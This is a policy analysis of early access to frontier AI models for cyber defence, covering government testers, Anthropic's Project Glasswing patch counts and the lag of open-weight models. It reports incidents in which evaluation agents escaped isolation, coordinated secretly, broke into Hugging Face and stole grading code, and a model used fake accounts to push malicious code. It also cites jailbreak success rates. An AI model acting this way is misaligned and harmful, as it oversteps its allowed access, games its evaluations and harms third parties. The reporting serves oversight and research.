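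Delaying AISI's access to a model also delays what may be the only government assessment that other countries' defenders can read. AISI publishes results that CAISI often doesn't, and CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public reports. Axios reported in May that the Commerce Department had renegotiated both agreements, but not whether the new terms allow such reports. CAISI did publish a long evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025, but it needed no one's permission because anyone could download them. There is a reasonable case for giving the home government access first, since a model that can break into British networks can break into American ones, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. But AISI's role is to test models, so keeping one from it does little to secure American systems.

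AISI had no legal right to see the models, and its access to American ones depends on the goodwill of companies that also have to stay on good terms with the US government. For about five weeks, from the Mythos 5.1 launch to the reported reversal, that arrangement failed for at least one model. A British law could require access to models sold in Britain, but would be hard to apply to a model offered only to American customers.

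### Who may publish, and who speaks first

Evaluators' working terms are mostly confidential, but METR described some of its own in its GPT-5 report. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. In exchange, METR got unusually deep access, including to the model's reasoning. It noted that it had not accepted the approval requirement for its other reports.

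Reading drafts lets developers catch errors and ask testers to remove details that would help an attacker. But requiring developers' approval also lets them block unfavorable findings, and testers who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their criticism. Readers can't tell how often this affects reports, because a published report doesn't show which findings a company removed.

In one case, readers can compare the developer's summary with the tester's own. OpenAI wrote in the system card that Astra solved 86 of 226 real-world hacking challenges set by Irregular, a security company, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The two accounts agree, and OpenAI included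 the finding that Astra had discovered serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But this is one well-documented case, and OpenAI had little reason to play down the results because it had already rated the model as critical.

OpenAI's control over timing is clearer. On 1 September, before any outside tester's results were out, it published its own account of Astra's safeguards, reporting that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) and Fortune (2026) both drew on the company's tests and repeated its claim that the model had found and used two previously unknown flaws.

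This resembles a close-hold embargo, in which a source gives reporters its account and prevents them from getting another in time. Here reporters could call anyone, but the only people who had tried the model and were free to discuss it were testers the company had chosen. Early errors and omissions are likely to spread with the first stories, as they do with exaggerated press releases.

Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* later described independent tests in which Astra went beyond the limits of its tasks and monitoring had gaps, although OpenAI had praised the model for respecting boundaries. Gooding was writing for Socket, a company that sells protection against this kind of attack. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card's section on alignment, meaning how well the model keeps to what its developers and users intend,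 to say that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable. The first version, which reporters had read six days earlier, should have included that caveat.

A better set of terms would borrow from vulnerability disclosure. The developer would have a fixed number of days to point out errors and ask for the removal of dangerous details, and the tester could publish on launch day even if the developer disliked the conclusions. The tester would also state in the report what the developer had asked it to cut. Developers would lose some control of launch-day news, but the launch wouldn't be delayed.

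### Danger before release

Danger can begin during testing, although all of this assumes that it begins when outsiders get the model. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation with agents, copies of a model that work through tasks without step-by-step instructions, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated afterwards, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also used others' work to run commands on the company's own research computers and retrieve private grading code.

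The agents ran without the safeguards used in the customer versions because the evaluation was meant to measure their full ability. In a blog post quoted by Axios, OpenAI later wrote that, based on tests after the event, it believed its production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards.

A model the public could already use most likely did the damage, with its safeguards off. OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved, and its follow-up tests all point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general sale since 9 July. OpenAI gave both models some of the hardest problems of the kind at the centre of the incident and planted a tempting shortcut in the surrounding test equipment. Without production safeguards, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55% of attempts at its highest effort setting, and Astra never did. In a sample of Sol's attempts,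 43% included speculation about contacting other agents. The tests don't rule out an unreleased relative of Sol among the agents.

If that is right, a launch embargo would not have prevented the break-in. The incident is still good evidence for the objection that internal use can be dangerous, because the same evaluation with a stronger unreleased model could have gone worse. OpenAI evidently agreed, because before using Astra widely inside the company, it encrypted the model's files, added monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task, and required the model to pass alignment tests. It also paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules.

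Anthropic drew a similar conclusion about its own models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers unreleased models and describes a review before a model's first internal use. Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. A year earlier, Apollo had advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 either to customers or inside the company.

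Outside testing can cause harm too. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Both Anthropic and AISI found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be due to improved training or a better ability to recognize tests.

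When more organisations get a model earlier, with its safeguards off, there are more places where an experiment can escape. Tests need to be properly isolated from the internet, and OpenAI now runs one of its main hacking benchmarks entirely offline. That protects bystanders but makes the test less realistic, because in a real attack the model could look things up and download tools.

Rules that take effect at launch don't cover any of this. A better rule would take effect the first time a developer lets a model act on its own with its safeguards off, and would require the developer to report what goes wrong. The US moved partly in that direction on 9 October, when President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such reports come after the harm, but they can warn other developers before they run the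 same test.

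## What defenders have done with early access to models

Defenders use early access to repair their own systems, and the largest attempt so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. It said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic did not design Glasswing as an experiment, but the project is the closest thing to a field test of a preparation window because Anthropic has published counts for most of the steps between finding a flaw and fixing it.

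### The first partners

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got the model, and some partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic's early searches found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. They also found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

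Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45. According to that report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

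Among the partners, Mozilla's result comes closest to providing a comparison group. It may understate the difference between the models, since Mozilla had already used the older one to remove some of the easier flaws, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. For the partners as a whole, Anthropic reported how many flaws were found but not how many were fixed. Many fixes do seem to have reached customers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included more than five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

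### From discovery to installation

Anthropic has published much more about open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. In wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, which would make a fake bank site look real. wolfSSL's developers have patched the flaw, but products that contain the library stay vulnerable until their owners install an update.

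The process typically starts when a model flags a possible flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the project's maintainers, who have to write and release a patch. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who have asked for them.

The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets cover flaws of every severity in open-source projects. The May figure for reviews is calculated from the share that the firms confirmed.

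| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that a security firm has reviewed | About 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the firms confirmed | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without an outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patches released | 97 | 629 |
| Patches that users have installed | No count | No count |

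Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day to maintainers, who released about three patches a day. At that pace, patching the other 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years, though some reports are wrong and maintainers will choose not to fix some real bugs.

The figures also allow a rough comparison with Google's Project Zero. By 20 August, every flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May was at least 90 days old. In early September its dashboard showed 421 patches in total. Even if all of those were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 26% of that group, compared with 80% within 90 days for Project Zero's 2026 reports. The gap is very large, even though the groups aren't directly comparable, because Project Zero mostly reports to large companies and its staff check each flaw first.

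In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the system was overloaded. Several maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Only the last two reasons still apply. Anthropic also said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 such flaws by then, so the average could include only the ones patched fastest.

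Organisations that own their code patch flaws faster. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did this without Mythos Preview, which suggests that having staff with the authority and time to change the code matters more at this stage than having the best model.

Part of the backlog is at Anthropic and its contractors. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 reports they had reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the rest were already known or weren't worth fixing, but Anthropic acknowledges that it holds many confirmed bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report. Other people may find these bugs in the meantime. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported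 them, which would not include any that attackers found and left unpatched.

### The dispute over the counts

According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), only 217 of the flaws found through Anthropic's Glasswing project had been fixed by November, 15 more than in September. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, is the project's most persistent critic and works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Poireault (2026) repeated the figure for a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

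The 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a separate public list that gives a hash for each flaw, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match. Maintainers have patched few of the flaws, but they are still patching them. Over the same two months, the number of patches on Anthropic's dashboard rose from 421 to 629. Anthropic should explain why its two counts differ. But Garrity himself found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, so the ledger is probably out of date.

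Garrity also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had jumped from two to 1,670, and took this as a sign that outsiders were finding the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, and says that many duplicates had already gone to maintainers. So some volunteer maintainers had been reading about the same bug more than once.

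His point about severity is better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The outside firms checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious and agreed with 62.4% of those ratings. Anthropic hasn't said who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the model did, the number of serious ones is probably closer to 6,000, which is still a lot for six weeks.

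The share of findings that turn out to be real is also in dispute. Anthropic puts it at 94.2%, but that covers only findings the firms reviewed, and it includes bugs that were already known or that maintainers won't fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by 6 November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Because curl is unusually well checked, other projects may find more of their reports useful. When nobody has sorted the good reports from the bad beforehand, maintainers have to do it.

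In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found something "fishy" in the May data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The ledger only partly resolves this objection, because outsiders can't check a flaw's details until the company publishes them.

### How the restriction ended

Anthropic said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards against misuse. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic released a safeguarded version of Mythos as Claude Fable 5 in early June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. The export controls of 12 June then made the model unavailable for the rest of the month.

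By October the company was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, with filters that block most security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access with fewer filters, for which security professionals can apply. The available models include Mythos 5.1, and members of Glasswing moved into one of the three tiers. Unlike a journal embargo, the preparation window therefore didn't end on launch day. As with GPT-6 Astra, vetted defenders kept most of the hacking ability to themselves, an advantage that lasts as long as the filters hold and no rival sells the same ability without them.

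The second group of partners had much less time. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, including many more from power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model, and Fable 5 came out about a week after the announcement. If Fable 5's filters had failed, many of these organisations would have had no head start.

### Who was left out, and what they were offered

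Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new partners came from more than 15 countries, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access. CX Today reported that British banks were still pushing for access.

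Choosing partners by the number of people they affect makes sense when places are scarce. It favours companies whose software is widely used, and a single patch from one of them can protect thousands of customers. A small hospital would gain little from searching code it can't change. It needs patches from its suppliers and staff with time to install them, and Glasswing provided neither directly. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

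Anthropic has since offered defenders some help that doesn't require access to the model. In August it began running Mythos 5 on business customers' code and giving them only the results, and it also offered $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Sharing only the results reaches more defenders without increasing the number of people who could misuse or leak the model.

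In October, Anthropic launched free scans for open-source projects, with reports that go straight to maintainers. It then had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). But Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established projects "already able to keep up" with reports of serious flaws, and that new projects don't usually qualify. A volunteer who is behind on reports needs help fixing the flaws. The original $100 million in credits paid for using the model, which can write patches as well as find flaws, while cash donations to open-source security groups came to $4 million.

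In the same month, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme to send engineers and models to operators of power, water and transport systems. It conceded that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that 11 companies had signed up to help. The article includes a warning that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". Many run on old equipment that operators can't easily shut down to update.

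Maintainers will also soon have less time. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the company's usual deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported in January 2027. In the same policy, Anthropic promises to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. Doing both will be hard unless Anthropic sends fewer reports or helps write more of the fixes.

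### Daybreak and Gold Eagle

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, started in May 2026 and gives vetted security teams models that refuse fewer of their requests. Cisco and CrowdStrike were partners in both Daybreak and Anthropic's Glasswing. OpenAI also let individual researchers apply once it had verified their identities, while Anthropic first chose organisations itself and later moved towards applications. OpenAI's approach reaches smaller defenders sooner, but it depends on identity checks, which don't stop a verified person from selling the vulnerabilities they find.

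No known public count follows the flaws found through Daybreak from discovery to patch, as Anthropic's does for Glasswing. Critics have been able to fault Glasswing in detail because Anthropic published its figures, so the lack of similar criticism of Daybreak doesn't show that it has worked better.

Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse, has published no known figures for reports or fixes. Anthropic took months to notice that it was sending maintainers the same bug twice. If OpenAI and Google reported that bug too, Gold Eagle could in principle merge all the reports before they reached the maintainer, which the developers can't do alone because none of them sees the others' reports. But the government would then hold a list of unfixed flaws in the world's most common software, which would be an attractive target for thieves.

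### Unauthorised access

In late March 2026, before Anthropic released Mythos, *Fortune* reported on draft announcements about the model that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store. Shares in cybersecurity companies, including future partners Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, fell sharply after an early report on the model, according to PYMNTS.

The more serious case involved access to the model itself. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them had access to Anthropic systems through work for a contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. They reportedly wanted to play with a new model and avoided hacking tasks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond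 the contractor's systems.

The worked model of launch windows gave 50 recipients a 0.5% chance of a leak on the first day. One case can't establish a rate, but this leak didn't come from a partner, and that estimate left out the developer's own suppliers. The developer can use usage logs to trace a leak only if someone is checking for unauthorized users, and the group apparently kept using the model for two weeks. Nobody reported that the model's weights had been stolen, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which it couldn't do with a stolen copy.

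### How to tell whether Glasswing prevented attacks

No published evidence shows that Glasswing prevented a software attack. The closest claim in Anthropic's May update is that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer that began with a hacked e-mail account. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity thinks this shows that the flaws were never very dangerous, but it could also be because maintainers patched them before attackers found them. Attackers may have found the two flaws they used on their own or learned of them from the patches.

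General attack trends don't help much either in judging Glasswing's effect. Attacks continued through the autumn, but there might have been more without it. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions recent outages and cyberattacks in the United States and elsewhere but doesn't link them to particular flaws.

The same difficulty arose with GPT-2 in 2019. Nine months after withholding the larger versions, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse and published the full model. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay had worked or that it had been unnecessary.

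Anthropic could create a comparison group with almost no extra work. It has far more candidates than reviewers, so many projects have to wait anyway. If it chose at random which of several equally important projects to review first, researchers could later compare attacks on the two groups. The test would need to be large. At the rate VulnCheck found, attackers would use about 23 of every 5,000 flaws. If early review halved that to 11 or 12, the difference would only just be distinguishable from chance.

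How quickly users install patches is easier to measure, though Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show it. Researchers could repeatedly scan public servers for some of the flaws the company has reported, as they did for Heartbleed.

The ledger could help answer the hardest question. Whenever attackers start using a new flaw, Anthropic could say whether the flaw was already in its ledger and when the maintainer heard about it. If Anthropic had known for months and the report was still waiting for a reviewer, the programme would have failed. If a patch had been out for weeks, users who installed it escaped the attack, and the programme could fairly take credit. Anthropic's commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day a hash appeared online, so an outside organisation would need to keep dated copies of the ledger.

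## How long a delay lasts against competitors and open-weight models

Defenders with early access lose their lead when someone else releases a comparable model without those restrictions. Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead over open-weight models for about five months, from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave it to its Glasswing partners, to 17 September, when CAISI, the US testing office, published an assessment of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the researchers' simulated tests.

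Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to make GLM-5.3 look reckless. But Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. In the worked model of launch windows, the time rivals take to catch up sets the longest delay that still helps defenders.

### How researchers calculate the lag

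*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a closed model with at least the same score first became publicly available to when the open-weight model came out. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag was 64 days.

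Customers could already use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro, so the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so measuring it at release makes open models look closer than they usually are.

Raschka counts only closed models that anyone can use. If a developer first restricts a model to partners, Raschka starts timing at the public release, so his measurement leaves out the partners' earlier access.

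Other researchers look back in the same way but use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons based on a general index, hacking, and reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and the institute's simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the longest tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model can finish in half of attempts. *How far behind are open models?* separated benchmarks with public questions from those with secret questions.

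| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 64 days at K3.1 Pro's release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
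| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains much of the difference between public and private benchmarks. Some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies running open models badly. The general indexes therefore probably understate the lag. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did better on benchmarks than in practice. He guessed that it was six months behind, while Raschka's method gives 95 days.

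Even indexes from the same company can give different results. When K3.1 Pro launched, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Raschka instead used the firm's Progress Index because the Intelligence Index's tests change between versions. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* describes the Progress Index as an estimate from item response theory, a method borrowed from exam scoring. It estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the models together, so that models which took different tests can share one scale.

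SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues against using a fixed set of benchmarks for every period. A benchmark that separated strong models from weak ones in 2023 may now be too easy for both. Estimates of the gap can also change sharply with a single release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds its widest gap, 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?* finds its narrowest gap a month later, around DeepSeek-R1.

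A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For open models it doubles every 3.9 months, and if both trends held, they would catch up in about 11 months. That forecast is fragile because one strong closed model can reopen the gap, and the data come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. If closed models start improving faster, the same four months will mean a larger difference in what attackers can do.

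### Why hacking ability may take longer to spread

Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking, the capability governments worry about most, than on the general indexes. In July, AISI estimated the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure comes from tests of long network attacks, which AISI gives less weight because it has few test networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalled in these tests because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan. It may have slightly underrated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

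The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers an explanation for the gap. The US government has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Those answers would cover general knowledge and programming but little hacking, because Anthropic's filters block most of it. If that's right, restricting a dangerous ability also slows the people who would copy it, so the restriction stays useful for longer.

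According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The ability came from security material scattered through general training data and from security exercises among the training tasks. Filters on another company's model can't stop a model from learning to hack this way, which counts against relying on them.

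On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

### How quickly an old ability gets cheap

A capability is less dangerous when only wealthy attackers can afford it than when anyone can run it a thousand times. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

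AISI found that the cost of some hacking tasks fell even more steeply. Tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 at list prices and $0.28 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the network, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

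K3's weights are open, but its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most attackers would have to rent machines or use somebody else's copy. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Defenders may therefore face well-funded attackers after a few months and many more attackers some months later.

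A model that lags behind the newest ones can also do damage. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Faster updates would protect those users better than a longer delay in releasing the newest closed model.

### What notice outsiders had of Kimi K3.1 Pro

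Moonshot AI put K3.1 Pro on sale the day it announced the model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their publication the next day. No hospital, software maker or government is known to have had the model before the public. So there was no preparation window, only 12 days' notice that the weights were coming.

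That notice had some value, because during those 12 days Moonshot could still block abusive accounts and testers could examine the model as ordinary customers. Governments had used such a period before. AISI and CAISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before K3's weights were due. On a simulated 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for the previous best open-weight model, according to NIST. Officials therefore had a preliminary assessment while Moonshot still had sole control of the weights. For K3.1 Pro, AISI published its results 34 days after the weights were released.

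Moonshot did take its own precaution by removing security-related data from both training stages that had raised the model's hacking ability, while keeping the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, and a version trained with the security data solved 90.5%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. K3 had solved 33.3%.

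So the cuts undid about a sixth of the gain since K3. Few developers publish a comparison like this, but outsiders can't check the 90.5% score because Moonshot released only the trimmed version. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, already scored 85.7%, so the trimming took little away from attackers. Someone with the weights may also be able to train the missing skill back in.

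Moonshot's rule for releasing weights may matter more than the cuts. The company doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 is consistent with that. If every open-weight developer followed such a rule, defenders could count on three months with a closed model before an equally capable one became free to download. But the rule is one company's promise, and the closed models whose release starts the three months have filters that stop many defenders from using the models' hacking skills.

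Open weights help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated because a criminal gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

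### What Anthropic's delays buy

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would use it to improve security and alignment. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

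A developer that delays a release already has the finished model. Chosen defenders can use it to find flaws, but a thief can steal it and the developer's own experiments can go wrong, as OpenAI's did in July. Delaying training instead postpones those dangers and gives the developer time to secure its computers before there is a new model to steal, but it also postpones defenders' use of the model.

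Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or at most about 7% of its length. An effect this small makes sense when competitors are close. If Anthropic would otherwise reach a dangerous capability three days before OpenAI, waiting six weeks would delay the capability's first appearance by only three days. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, so it may recover some of the lost time.

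The estimate measures how much time the world gains. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic still gets six weeks to work on its own security and alignment, and the benefit depends on how well it uses that time.

The pause in general release has a similar limit. Fable 5.1 came out two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the two tied on the Intelligence Index. A developer that holds back a model in that situation can avoid a failure of its own filters, but it can't keep that level of ability from the public for long. Ending the pause when the filters improve is better than ending it after a fixed number of days. However, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has kept to that condition unless they know what standard the filters have to meet.

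Anthropic's 14-day wait applies inside the company. Models now do much of the work of building their successors, so a flaw in one could affect the next before any customer saw it. Two weeks gives staff time to look for such flaws, though Apollo Research found 12 days too short for a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to wait

If all the leading American developers paused together, the delay could last until someone outside the group caught up. Based on the estimates for hacking, that would take roughly four to seven months, or possibly longer if the outsiders depend on copying the leaders' models.

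Under US antitrust law, a company may delay its own product, but competitors generally may not agree to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Public statements are much weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract or a private meeting. Still, a company's lawyers may now advise it not to announce that it would slow down if its rivals did, and any joint delay would have to start with that offer.

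Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work doesn't need to wait for one. He is right about much of that work, since developers already share information about vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. But setting a common launch date is legally much riskier than warning a competitor about a jailbreak.

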